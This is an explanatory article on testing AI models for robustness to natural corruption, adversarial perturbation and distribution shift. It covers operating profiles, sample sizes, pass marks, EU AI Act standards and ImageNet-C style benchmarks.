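# Testing AI models under natural corruption, deliberate attack and changed deployment environments

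## What robustness testing tries to predict

Robustness testing measures how an AI model's performance changes when its inputs differ from the data its developers used to train and first test it. Inputs can differ because a camera fogs up, a clinic buys a different scanner, or somebody alters an image to make the model err. Engineers run these tests before release because clean accuracy, the share of correct answers on unaltered test data, can badly overstate how well a model will perform in its deployment environment. The deployment environment is the set of conditions in which people use the model: the place and time, the users, and the sensors, hardware and software.

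One example is the national peat map that Natural England, the government's adviser on the natural environment, published in May 2025. Surveyors had not visited most of the land, so a machine-learning model predicted whether each ten-metre cell in the country had peaty soil, using satellite images, terrain measurements, geology and old land-use records. *A new peat map for England* (Waters and Jones, 2025) gave the map's overall accuracy as over 95% for the extent of peaty soils. Landowners soon began posting errors underneath the announcement. One wrote that the map put 87 cm of peat on top of Haytor, a granite outcrop on Dartmoor, and that the other tors looked just as wrong. An agronomist found deep peat mapped on a client's mineral soil and suspected that the satellite image was taken when the field was black with slurry. Natural England replied that the map would miss some peat and show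 some where none exists, and that nobody should act on a single site without checking it in person.

These complaints don't refute the 95%. England covers roughly 130,000 square kilometres, so a map that is wrong about 5% of that area would have errors across about 6,500 square kilometres, enough to produce many complaints. The complaints also don't include a count of the fields the map got right. The pattern of reported errors is more informative than their number, because they cluster on particular kinds of ground. Farmers Weekly's *Flawed peat map risks land use and funding mistakes* adds water and evening shadows to the list, and reports that the Forestry Commission has built the data into its own tools without clear warnings. The Dartmoor farmer Cat Frampton, whom the magazine interviewed, blames too little testing in places without peat. That can't be quite right, since the training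 data held about three records of absence for every record of presence. The problem is more likely to be where those records came from.

### Training data, test data and what a score estimates

A developer of a model like this one starts with labelled examples, each an input paired with the right answer. *Principles for Evaluation of AI/ML Model Performance and Robustness* (Brown, Curtis and Goodwin, 2021) describes the usual way of dividing them. An algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to reduce its errors on the training data. Too much adjustment can make the model worse on new examples, because it has in effect memorised the old ones (overfitting). Developers therefore hold back some of the training data, typically 10–20%, as validation data, and use it to choose between candidate models. They then use the model's score on test data, which played no part in training or in that choice,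 to estimate its performance on examples not yet collected.

The estimate holds for a particular population of examples. Write $D$ for the distribution from which the test examples came, $x$ for an input, $y$ for its correct label and $f$ for the model. The test score estimates

$$P_{(x,y)\sim D}\big(f(x)=y\big),$$

the probability that the model is right about a fresh example from $D$. With $n$ independent test examples and a true accuracy of $p$, the standard error of the estimate is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. For an accuracy of 95% and 10,000 examples that comes to about 0.2 percentage points, which looks very reassuring. But the 0.2 points cover only the luck of the draw from $D$. If the model then goes to work on some other distribution, a larger $n$ does nothing to help. Brown and colleagues make the same point when they separate the size of a test set from its diversity: more samples shrink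 the random error, while a poor choice of samples leaves a bias whose direction the tester doesn't know.

The bias can be large. Suppose a soil model is right on 97% of soft ground and 40% of rocky ground, and 2% of the test points are rocky. Its test score is 0.98 × 97% + 0.02 × 40%, or about 96%. In a district where a fifth of the land is rocky, the same model's accuracy would fall to about 86%, even though its accuracy on each kind of ground hasn't changed.

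Something like this may have happened with the peat map. According to Natural England's *England Peat Map Project Final Report*, surveyors could go only where they had permission, which introduced some selection bias, and the soil survey concentrated on places such as lowland peat and the margins of larger peatlands. The combined records were so heavily clustered that the modellers thinned them to at most five per 100-metre square. They then trained the model on a random 75% of the observations and computed their scores on the other 25%. They also used spatial cross-validation, which holds out whole areas in turn, but the scores come from the random 25%. When clustered records are split at random, many test points lie close to a training point, and nearby soils tend to be alike. The published figure is therefore a reasonable estimate for land resembling the land in the records, but granite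 summits may barely be represented in it.

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) observed in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* that researchers judge most image classifiers on images from the training distribution, even though many classifiers are later used on low-quality or damaged images.

### Shift, corruption and attack

Brown and colleagues illustrate their terms with a model that reads handwritten digits. Suppose the model is given a black-and-white scan of a 7. If the scanner adds speckle, that is a natural corruption, which is damage or change to an input that nobody designed to mislead the model. If someone works out which background pixels to change, and by how much, so that this particular model no longer reads a 7, the result is an adversarial example, an input altered on purpose to make the model err. A person might still see a 7 in both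 images. If the office replaces its scanners and every digit arrives in colour, that is a distribution shift, a difference between the data developers used for training or testing and the data the model receives in use. Hospital models have failed at new sites for much the same reason.

A shift in conditions can do more harm than its description suggests. Defense One's article *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* recounts US Air Force general Daniel Simpson's description of a test of an experimental target recogniser. The program performed well on data from a sensor that looked for a single missile at an oblique angle. On data from another sensor, looking for several missiles from almost directly above, it was right perhaps 25% of the time. Simpson was more worried that the program reported 90% confidence, so its output gave no sign that it was often wrong. The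 25% is one officer's rough figure, with no sample size, and the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so the account doesn't show which change caused the drop in accuracy. Still, a tester who had tried only the oblique view would have had no reason to hold the program back.

The categories overlap. Speckle on one scan is a corruption, but a scanner that adds speckle to every scan has also shifted the distribution, and researchers divide the categories differently. Chen and Das (2023), in *AI Maintenance*, count common corruptions as a form of unseen data, alongside changes over time, and treat attacks separately because they assume an adversary. Brown and colleagues group noise and attacks under "sample uncertainty", since both make small changes to individual inputs, and reserve "distribution uncertainty" for changes in the whole population. Either grouping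 works, but the word "robust" causes confusion when used alone. Hendrycks and Dietterich noted that vision researchers often used it interchangeably with "adversarially robust", whereas people working on speech recognition mostly worried about street noise and background chatter.

### Average-case and worst-case accuracy

To measure performance under natural corruption, Hendrycks and Dietterich proposed averaging over a set of corruptions $C$:

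$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\Big[P_{(x,y)\sim D}\big(f(c(x))=y\big)\Big]$$

Here $c$ is one corruption, such as speckle of a given strength, and $c(x)$ is the input with that corruption applied. The inner probability is the model's accuracy on inputs corrupted by $c$, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages the accuracies over the corruptions. Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025) explain in *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* that the straightforward way to compute this average is to make a corrupted copy of the test set for each corruption, score the model on every copy and take the mean.

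A plain mean gives each corruption equal weight, whereas the original definition uses weights that approximate how often each one occurs in the real world. Siedel and colleagues concede that we can't be certain of those frequencies. The mean is therefore good for comparing two models on the same list of corruptions, but much less reliable as a forecast for a given street or factory, since fog may make up a fifteenth of the list and almost never occur there.

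For deliberate attacks, testers use worst-case accuracy, the share of inputs on which the model stays correct under every change that the attacker may make:

$$P_{(x,y)\sim D}\big(f(x+\delta)=y\ \text{ for every } \delta \text{ with } \|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon\big)$$

The symbol $\delta$ is the change added to the input, $\|\delta\|_p$ is its size, and $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget, the largest size allowed. For images, the size might be the Euclidean norm (the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes) or the largest change to any one pixel. Hendrycks and Dietterich instead write the quantity as the minimum over $\delta$ of the model's accuracy on $x+\delta$. Read literally, their formula applies the same $\delta$ to all inputs, which is a weaker attack than choosing a separate $\delta$ for each. The definition above follows Brown and colleagues, who describe the per-input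 version.

A model can have high average accuracy and still do terribly in the worst case. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a test allows 10,000 different changes to each image, and that exactly one of them fools the model for every image. The model will be right 99.99% of the time when changes are picked at random, but its worst-case accuracy is zero because every image has a change that fools it.

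An attacker can choose changes that would rarely occur by chance, and on large inputs these can have far more effect than random changes of the same size. A very simple model might multiply each pixel by a weight and add up the results, with all the weights equal in size to $w$. If each of $d$ pixels changes by $\varepsilon$, up or down at random, the effects mostly cancel and the total typically moves by about $\varepsilon w\sqrt{d}$. If an attacker instead matches the direction of each change to the sign of the weight, the effects all add up and the total moves by $\varepsilon w d$. For a digit image of 28 by 28 pixels, $d$ is 784, so the chosen change is about 28 times as effective as a typical random one, although each pixel changes by the same amount. Real neural networks are more complicated, but the same gap appears wherever one behaves roughly like a weighted sum over small changes.

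Robustness to deliberate attack doesn't guarantee robustness to natural corruption. Brown and colleagues call the result under optimised perturbations a lower bound on robustness, which is right when the changes being compared are of the same kind and size. Heavy fog changes nearly every pixel by a large amount, far outside the small budgets that attack researchers often use. A model with excellent worst-case accuracy within such a budget may therefore still be useless in fog.

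### The Lincoln Laboratory principles

By 2021 researchers had published most of these ideas, but in separate papers. Brown and colleagues at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, a federally funded research centre, combined them into a procedure for the US Department of Defense, where in their experience many programmes skipped checks that machine-learning researchers took for granted. Their report is an early description of the practice and does not test whether it works. Its performance graphs are sketches not based on measurements, and Brown and colleagues expect, but do not show, that models which do well on shifted data will need fewer updates in the field.

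They divide the work between three parties. The developer designs the model, using training and validation data. The evaluator sets the requirements and checks the finished model on test data that the developer has never seen. The operator, in their setting often a soldier, uses the model and monitors how it performs. They separate these roles because a developer wants a model that works but has an even stronger motive to pass the evaluation. If a test rewards memorising a known set of examples, the developer will tend to produce a model that has memorised them. Evaluators should also tell operators which conditions they tested, because the score does not show how the model will perform outside them. NIST (2026), the US standards institute, still described best practices and validated methods for the operator's task of monitoring AI systems after deployment as nascent.

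The report first recommends using representative test data. An evaluator should list what varies in use, such as the size and material of the objects, the position and sensitivity of the sensor, the weather and the time of day, and estimate how likely each variation is. If these estimates are guesses, Brown and colleagues suggest scoring the model separately on subsets of the test data. For the peat map, a separate score for rocky uplands would have been more useful to a Dartmoor farmer than the national score.

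The Lincoln paper also calls for a strict separation of design data from evaluation data. Once anyone has used a test set to tune a model in any way, it counts as training data. By that standard the peat map's scores are a little less reliable, since Natural England both built and scored the models, and used held-back data to choose the probability (40%) above which a cell counts as peaty. With tens of thousands of records, the resulting bias is probably small compared with the effect of where the records came from. The paper offers several ways to keep a test set clean. The evaluator can use a new one each time, send the developer only the inputs and score the returned answers, or require the developer to hand over the model and test it in private. The paper also recommends that developers predict their own test score in advance, because a large gap between the prediction and the result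 is a sign of overfitting.

The third recommendation is to test small perturbations, both random and worst-case, and to report the two results separately. Brown and colleagues want the worst-case test even where an attack seems unlikely, because it may expose weaknesses that random noise misses. They recommend plotting performance against the size of the change, which gives a robustness curve, and they would accept a model with slightly more errors on clean data if its curve falls gently. They also warn that adding synthetic noise to a recording is easy but isn't the same as having a person repeat the phrase in a noisy room, and that relating the two can be difficult. They would test both where possible.

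Last, the evaluator should test on shifted distributions, such as data from a new sensor or with a type of target missing from the original sets. The evaluator can plot the results on the same kind of curve, with the horizontal axis now showing the distance between the old data and the new. That distance might be a standard statistical measure, such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or one devised by experts in the field. To choose realistic shifts, the evaluator needs to know where the model will be used, and must also decide how much performance to demand on each shift. Brown and colleagues give only a rule of thumb for setting that requirement, which is that it may be more lenient the further the new data lie from what the designers assumed.

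## Describing the deployment environment and setting pass marks

Brown and colleagues leave the evaluator to find out where the model will be used and to decide how well it must perform there. Both steps come before any testing. Suppose a port wants a model to watch images from fixed cameras above a ferry berth and raise an alarm when a small boat drifts into the ferry's path. The developer's test score is good, but the test images came from a marina in summer, and the port needs the alarm most on bad winter nights.

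### Writing an operating profile

The port begins by listing what can change from one image to the next. The staff who use the cameras are usually the best source, because they know things no specification mentions, such as that low sun blinds the second camera on winter mornings. The port then uses records to quantify these changes. The weather station logs visibility, the cameras store their exposure settings, and maintenance tickets show how often someone cleaned a lens. All of these records have gaps. The weather station may be a kilometre inland, and staff tend to delete footage they can't use, so the archive will probably contain too few images of the worst conditions.

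The result is an operating profile, a list of the conditions expected in use, with the share of inputs expected under each. With invented figures, the port's profile might look like this:

| Factor | Usual (0) | Moderate (1) | Severe (2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | daylight, 60% | dusk or floodlights, 30% | near-dark, 10% |
| Visibility | over 5 km, 90% | 1–5 km, 8% | under 1 km, 2% |
| Camera shake from wind | under 1 pixel, 75% | 1–3 pixels, 20% | over 3 pixels, 5% |
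| Water on the lens | dry, 85% | a few drops, 12% | many drops, 3% |
| Focus | sharp, 94% | slightly soft, 5% | blurred, 1% |

Each share is a proportion of images, not hours. If the ferry stops running in thick fog and the port switches the model off, those hours add no images. In a gale, a camera that records only when something moves may produce far more images than usual, nearly all of them of waves.

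Separate shares for each factor can also mislead when the factors are linked. Suppose 5% of images have strong shake and 3% have many drops on the lens. Gales cause both, so if two-thirds of the wettest images come from gales, shake and drops occur together in 2% of images. Treating them as independent would give 5% × 3% = 0.15%, about one-thirteenth of the true share. A careful profile therefore records joint shares for factors that tend to occur together. The tester will also need these shares as weights when combining the results into one estimate.

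The levels should span the conditions that will occur at the port. NRTK's *Concepts of Robustness in Computer Vision*, part of the documentation for the Natural Robustness Toolkit, an open-source library from the software company Kitware, warns against arbitrary numerical sweeps. One reason is that many effects saturate. Once blur has removed all useful detail, more blur changes nothing, and if the sweep goes that far, most of the test images will be ones no camera at the berth would produce. Stopping the sweep too early is worse, because performance may collapse just beyond the last value tried.

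### From conditions to simulated tests

For each factor in the profile the tester needs some way of producing test inputs. NRTK's *Operational Risk Factors in Computer Vision* is a useful model for this step. It ties each condition to a root cause, to a perturbation (here, a function that alters existing test images to imitate the condition) and to the parameters that control it. Six of its nine simulated conditions are:

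| Condition | Root cause | Perturbation | Key parameters | NRTK's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-frequency vibration | sensor | Jitter | horizontal and vertical jitter | high |
| Mist, fog or snow | optical path | Haze | haze factor, depth map | high |
| Water droplets on the lens | sensor | WaterDroplet | size range, number of drops | high |
| Atmospheric turbulence | optical path | TurbulenceAperture | altitude, aperture, exposure time | high |
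| Extreme illumination | target | Brightness | brightness factor | low |
| Target out of focus | sensor | Defocus | horizontal and vertical strength | low |

The other three cover sensor noise, lens distortion and the resolution of the optics.

The parameters aren't in the same units as the port's records. The weather station reports visibility in metres, but the haze function takes a factor and a depth map, which gives the distance from the camera to each part of the scene. Somebody has to match the factor to visibility, perhaps by adjusting it until the simulated images resemble archive images from a day with 1 km visibility. Otherwise, "moderate haze" in the results doesn't correspond to any known visibility at the berth.

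The entries in NRTK's last column, labelled "severity", are general ratings of the risk, not the strength at which a tester applies the corruption. The documentation gives no criteria for them. A low rating for poor focus may suit a well-maintained camera, but it would be a bad reason to skip the test at a port where the autofocus often fails.

NRTK describes twelve further factors for which it offers no perturbation, and this list is just as useful. Some concern the scene or the camera: shadows, glare, clouds, dirt on the lens, the switch to a monochrome night mode, and a viewing angle that differs from the training data. The others concern the video and its accompanying data: wrong metadata, metadata printed over the image, compression glitches, interrupted feeds, unstable frame rates and sudden camera movements. The target recogniser in General Daniel Simpson's story was tested from a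 new viewing angle, among other changes, so NRTK alone would not have reproduced that test.

Testers still need to cover conditions that NRTK has no function to simulate. Some of these faults are easy to stage without it. Deleting frames from a recording imitates an unstable feed, shifting the timestamps gives wrong metadata, and a technician can smear salt on a spare lens in an afternoon. Glare and new viewing angles are harder to stage and usually require new recordings or a 3D model of the site. If none of this is practical, the test plan should list the factor as untested, because readers may otherwise assume that a factor missing from the results was harmless.

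### Limiting the combinations

Several conditions can change at once, and the port's five factors at three levels each give $3^5 = 243$ combinations. Simulating all of them on stored images may take only some computing time, so there is little reason to test fewer. Reducing the number matters when each combination needs a staged recording, a day of waiting for the weather, or hours of labelling.

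A pairwise covering array is a smaller set of runs in which every level of each factor appears at least once with every level of every other factor. Five factors make 10 pairs of factors, each pair has 9 combinations of levels, and the array must therefore cover 90 combinations. A single run covers 10 of them at once, one for each pair of factors. Charles Colbourn's published tables of covering arrays give a size of 11 runs for this case. One such array follows, using the level numbers in the port's profile:

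| Run | Light | Visibility | Shake | Water | Focus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 7 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 10 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 11 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

To check it, choose any two columns and read down them: all nine pairs of levels appear, two of them twice.

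These 11 runs include only 110 of the 270 three-way combinations of the five factors' levels. No run sets more than two factors to severe, so the array never tests a storm at night, which combines near-darkness, violent shaking and a soaked lens. The port should worry about this combination, and two of its three conditions tend to occur together in the profile. The tester should add such runs by hand. An array of 33 runs can cover every three-way combination, and the extra runs may be worthwhile if failures are dangerous.

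Covering arrays come from software testing, where a bug either appears or doesn't, and a particular pair of settings often triggers it. Damage to an image is more likely to add up gradually, and NRTK warns that the combined effect of several parameters can differ from the sum of their separate effects. Passing all 11 runs is therefore weaker evidence for a vision model than for ordinary software. Failures are also hard to diagnose with the array. If the model does poorly in run 2, any of the four factors changed in that run could be responsible, which is the same problem that spoiled General Simpson's comparison. Testing each factor alone at its moderate and severe levels, with run 1 as the baseline, takes ten more runs, and the total of 21 is still far fewer than 243.

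### How many inputs each condition needs

Each run needs enough inputs for its score to mean something. If the model's true error rate in a condition is $p$ and the tester scores $n$ independent inputs, the usual 95% interval has a half-width of about

$$E = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n = \frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{E^2}.$$

For an error rate of 10% and a margin of 3 percentage points, $n$ is 384.2, which rounds up to 385 inputs per condition. Halving the margin to 1.5 points requires four times as many inputs, about 1,540.

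The port cares mostly about boats that the model misses, so its sample size must count only images that contain a boat. If one image in fifty does, 385 images chosen at random will contain about eight boats, and the port would need more than 19,000 images to get 385 with a boat. Video also reduces the effective sample size, because twenty consecutive frames of the same boat are nearly identical, and a model that misses the boat in one frame will probably miss it in the next. A common correction divides the number of frames by $1+(m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of frames per clip and $\rho$ is the correlation between errors in the same clip. With 20 frames per clip and an illustrative correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 10.5, so 385 frames provide about as much information as 37 independent ones.

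The formula fails when errors are very rare. If the model makes no errors, the formula gives a margin of zero, even though the true error rate may be above zero. The rule of three covers this case. A model with error rate $p$ gets $n$ inputs all right with probability $(1-p)^n$, which falls to 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$. After zero errors in 385 inputs, testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 0.8%. Supporting a claim of fewer than one error in a thousand takes about 3,000 inputs without a mistake. For small but non-zero error counts, testers normally use the Wilson or Clopper–Pearson interval, which most statistics packages include.

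Testing more conditions also makes it more likely that at least one confidence interval misses the true value. With 11 independent conditions and a 95% interval for each, that probability is $1-0.95^{11}$, or 43%. Raising the confidence that all 11 intervals contain their true values to 95%, while keeping the margin at 3 points, roughly doubles the requirement to 800 inputs per condition.

Comparisons need fewer test images, at least when the tester applies the corruption to the same images used in the clean test. Suppose, with invented counts, that haze turns 30 correct answers out of 1,000 into errors and 10 errors into correct answers. Accuracy drops by 2 points, with a margin of error of about 1.2 points because only the 40 changed answers contribute to the noise. With separate sets of 1,000 clean and 1,000 hazy images, error rates of 10% and 12% would give a margin of about 2.7 points,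 too wide to show that the drop was real.

### Setting pass marks before testing

A pass mark is the performance a model must reach in a given condition. The tester sets it before running any tests because, once the results arrive, everyone involved knows which figure would let the release go ahead, and the mark can slip without anyone being dishonest. Suppose the model detects 88% of boats in fog. A month earlier, the port's pilots might have demanded 90%, but now 88% looks close, fog is rare and the contract has a delivery date. The tester also chooses the metric in advance, since a model that looks poor on missed boats may look fine on overall accuracy. NRTK likewise tells users to set acceptable ranges based on operational consequences before running experiments.

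The pass mark also needs a rule for uncertainty. If the port allows a 10% miss rate and only checks whether the observed rate is 10% or lower, a model that really misses 12% will pass a test of 385 boats about one time in nine. The port could instead demand 95% confidence that the true rate is below 10%, which allows at most 28 misses in 385, or 7.3%. But a good model with a true miss rate of 8% would fail this stricter rule about two times in three. To accept such models and still reject bad ones, the port needs a larger test.

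NRTK distinguishes a material change, which calls for a fix or a restriction on use, from a nominal one, which stays within acceptable bounds. In its example, a 2% drop in detection accuracy might be nominal for counting vehicles but material for identifying threats. If accuracy falls from 97% to 95%, a traffic counter that sees 10,000 vehicles a day will miss 200 more, but a planner who knows the rate can correct the total by dividing by 0.95. With the same drop, a weapons scanner will miss five weapons per hundred instead of three, and no similar correction can find them. False alarms need a separate pass mark. If a scanner checks 100,000 bags a day, a false-alarm rate 2 points higher means about 2,000 more searches.

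Pass marks should also depend on how well other safeguards catch the model's errors. Suppose a human lookout at the port spots 95% of the boats that the model misses in clear weather, but only half of them in fog. A 10% miss rate then leaves 0.5% of boats unseen in clear weather and 5% in fog. This counts against the rule of thumb from Brown and colleagues that requirements may relax as conditions move further from what the designers assumed. Relaxing the mark makes sense if the port can stop the ferry or post more lookouts in fog. If it can't, the mark should be stricter for fog than for clear weather.

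### What law and standards require

Some providers in the European Union will have a legal duty to do this kind of work. Article 15 of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout their lifecycle, according to the European Commission's *Article 15* page. Providers must declare accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. The systems must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment, and must resist attempts by outsiders to exploit their weaknesses, including with adversarial examples. The article sets no numerical threshold for an appropriate level, but it requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

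These duties don't apply yet. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, credit assessment and law enforcement, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already under EU safety law, such as medical devices. The original date for the Annex III uses was 2 August 2026 (National Law Review). Systems on the market before the relevant date must comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards, except those intended for public authorities, which must comply by 2 August 2030.

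Late standards were one reason for the delay. A provider is legally presumed to comply with part of the Act if it follows the matching harmonised standard, meaning one whose reference the Commission has published in the EU's Official Journal. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), in a version updated in October 2026, reports that the Commission requested standards in May 2023 and that the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed both the first deadline of April 2025 and an extension to August 2025. CEN and CENELEC (2025) then adopted what they called an exceptional and temporary measure, under which they skip the formal vote on a draft that does well in its public enquiry and leave the comments for the next version. The first harmonised standard, EN 18286, arrived in October 2026 and covers quality management. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) confirms that its presumption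 of conformity extends to Article 17 of the Act, so a provider that follows it gains no presumption of compliance with Article 15.

The robustness standard is much further behind. The German standards institute's register entry for DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* shows a project from May 2025 that combined accuracy and robustness in one document. DIN now lists robustness as a separate project, EN 18229-5, with a start date of 4 August 2026. That leaves less than 16 months before the first application date, and the committee has already missed two deadlines. Another draft, prEN 18282 on cybersecurity, covers attacks. It went to public enquiry in May 2026 and is due to be published in January 2027, according to CEN and CENELEC's *prEN 18282* page.

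Providers can meanwhile turn to the international series ISO/IEC 24029, which covers only neural networks. Part 1, an overview, sorts assessment methods into three kinds. Statistical methods measure the drop in performance from an undamaged reference set, formal methods prove properties under restrictive assumptions, and empirical methods rely on experiment and expert judgement. Part 2 describes the formal methods. Part 3, which ISO's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* lists as a final draft awaiting approval, explains how to select, apply and manage statistical methods. Part 3 should help a provider design a test, but its summary doesn't mention pass marks.

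Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Vagueness*, argue that a general standard can't supply this missing detail. They say "robust" means little until someone states which aspect of performance must stay stable and which changes it must withstand, and that the answers depend on the use, the data and the type of model. They compare two studies of neural networks that classify medical images. One tested a kidney-cancer model with six kinds of deliberate attack. The other trained a tuberculosis model on chest X-rays from a Chinese hospital and tested it on American ones. The tests had almost nothing in common, although both studies used the same measure of performance. The comparison is weaker support for the argument than it first appears, because it shows what two groups of researchers chose to study, which may not be all that each use requires. The kidney-cancer model was also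 applied to data from another institution, so a change of site was a concern there too.

They propose a layered system. General standards would define terms and principles, and standards for each domain would list the relevant risks. The European standards bodies would also maintain a shared repository of recommended practices and benchmarks. Providers could report their experiences there and propose new methods, which would supplement the recommended practices until the next official update. They point out that the Commission's request to the standards bodies allows for specifications by domain and asks for at least a range of technical options.

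There is still a good case for fixed thresholds. The Commission's request also calls for concrete, verifiable specifications, and an inspector can verify "at least 90% at 1 km visibility" far more easily than "appropriate for the context". A common mark makes products comparable and spares a small company the cost of justifying its own. It also takes the decision away from the party with the strongest motive to set the mark low, which is why Brown and colleagues had the evaluator set it. Tamponi and colleagues share part of this worry, as they object to vague standards for leaving room for arbitrary choices.

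A single pass mark for every high-risk system would be a mistake, because a 2-point drop has different consequences in a traffic counter and a weapons scanner. Fixed marks make most sense within a narrow use, such as detecting tuberculosis on chest X-rays, where experts can agree on the test conditions and measure the harm from each error. A standard covering many uses could instead fix the procedure, requiring a written operating profile, a minimum number of inputs per condition, and pass marks that the provider records, with reasons, before the first test.

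## Testing on corrupted images and video

Images are a convenient place to start testing for natural corruption because a short program can blur or darken a photograph without changing its correct label. A mildly blurred photograph of a boat still shows a boat, so testers can reuse labelled images.

The tester first scores the model on the undamaged images, then applies one corruption to every image at its mildest severity and scores the model again, repeating this at each higher severity. Plotting the scores against severity gives the robustness curve for that corruption. The tester combines corruptions last, because those results are hard to interpret without the separate curves. The original images, the preprocessing and the model's settings must stay the same throughout, and the tester should fix the random seed so that a second run adds the same noise. Standard tools handle most of this.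 For example, *Corruption Benchmarking*, part of the documentation for the open-source object-detection library MMDetection, describes a script that lets a user specify the model, corruptions and severities in one command, where severity 0 means clean images.

### ImageNet-C and the corruption error

Hendrycks and Dietterich set the standard protocol in 2019 with ImageNet-C. They took the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and applied 15 corruptions:

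- three kinds of noise (Gaussian, shot and impulse)
- four kinds of blur (defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom)
- snow, frost, fog and changed brightness
- changed contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each corruption has five severities, which makes 75 corrupted versions of the test set. For each corruption $c$, they compute a corruption error:

$$\mathrm{CE}_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\text{baseline}}_{s,c}}$$

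Here $E_{s,c}$ is the share of images that the model gets wrong under corruption $c$ at severity $s$. Dividing by a baseline model's errors adjusts for some corruptions being harder than others. The baseline is AlexNet, a network from 2012. The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of the 15 corruption errors.

The following error rates, in per cent, are invented:

| | Clean | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Sum of 1–5 | Corruption error |
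|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 25 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 250 | 100% |
| Model A | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 200 | 80% |
| Model B | 4 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 85 | 95 | 200 | 80% |

Both models are wrong 40% of the time on average, not 80%. Model A gets worse by the same amount at each severity step, while model B is excellent up to severity 3 and nearly useless beyond it. B is clearly the better choice if severities 4 and 5 never occur at the port, but it is dangerous if they occur on winter nights.

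The corruption error also leaves out how well each model did on clean images. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore offer a relative version, which subtracts the clean error from every term before dividing. For model A this gives (200 − 50) / (250 − 125), or 120%. Model A is 20% better than the baseline on corruption error but 20% worse on the relative version, because its errors start lower and rise further. A real network, the standard ResNet-50 from 2015, showed a similar pattern. Its mCE was 76.7% but its relative mCE was 105.0%, so most of its advantage over AlexNet came from better accuracy on clean images. The relative version isn't a safer guide for a buyer, because a model can do well on it by having a high error on clean images.

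The choice of baseline can reverse a ranking. Suppose model P errs on 20% of blurred images and 60% of snowy ones, and model Q on 30% and 48%. If the baseline's errors are 40% and 80%, P has the lower mean relative error, 62.5% to Q's 67.5%. If they are 80% and 60%, Q has the lower mean, 58.8% to P's 62.5%. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) usefully reports the plain average error beside the mCE. It also notes that research groups have used slightly different pipelines for ImageNet-C, so even two figures with the same baseline may not be comparable.

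### Results for current vision models

The best models can now have similar accuracy on clean images but very different robustness to corruption, whereas in 2019 networks with similar clean error rates had fairly similar corruption errors. *DINOv3* (2025) compares several backbones, which are large general-purpose networks that turn an image into features, by training a simple classifier on top of each. Seven of them score between 87.3% and 89.3% on clean ImageNet images, but their ImageNet-C scores (lower is better) range from 19.6 for DINOv3 to 33.0 for EVA-CLIP. SigLIP 2 is slightly more accurate than DINOv3 on clean images (89.1% against 88.4%) but scores 30.0 on the corrupted ones. DINOv3's own developers ran this comparison, but other work has found a similar pattern. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites a benchmark of models that answer questions about images,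 in which robustness and accuracy were only weakly correlated.

Object detectors have become much better at handling corrupted images. They are usually scored by average precision (AP), which runs from 0 to 100 and rewards finding each object and drawing its box accurately. The older detectors in MMDetection's results kept about 50–65% of their clean AP under the same 15 types of corruption. In *GramLoop*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026) measured 54.9 AP under corruption for a detector that uses DINOv3, which is 84% of its clean score of 65.6.

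An average this good can still include a large drop on one type of corruption. Chen and colleagues also tested DINOv3 on segmentation, where the model labels every pixel. Its score, the mean overlap between predicted and true regions, was 62.6 on clean images and averaged 56.6 under corruption. It fell only to 62.0 with altered contrast, but to 42.4 with zoom blur. Zoom blur might occur with a camera on a ferry's bow, but never with a fixed camera at the berth.

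Vision-language models, which answer written questions about images, can do worse on slightly blurred images than on very dark ones. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 11 such models with openly available weights in 133 corrupted settings. On MMBench, a set of multiple-choice questions, nine of the models lost an average of 1.6 points when the images were very dark, but 8.1 points under the mildest frosted-glass blur, which a person would hardly notice. The largest drop was 34 points, which one model lost under a high-severity upsampling effect. Saxena and colleagues suspect the cause is how these models divide an image into patches, because glass blur moves pixels around within a patch while darkening leaves them in place. They haven't tested this explanation. The models they studied have at most 30 billion parameters, so larger commercial models may behave differently.

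They also ran every model without the images, as anyone testing such models should. On MMMU-Pro, a set of harder academic questions, Qwen3-VL-4B answered 31.5% correctly with the images and 24.4% without them. Corrupting the images made little difference on average, but only because the model gained so little from them.

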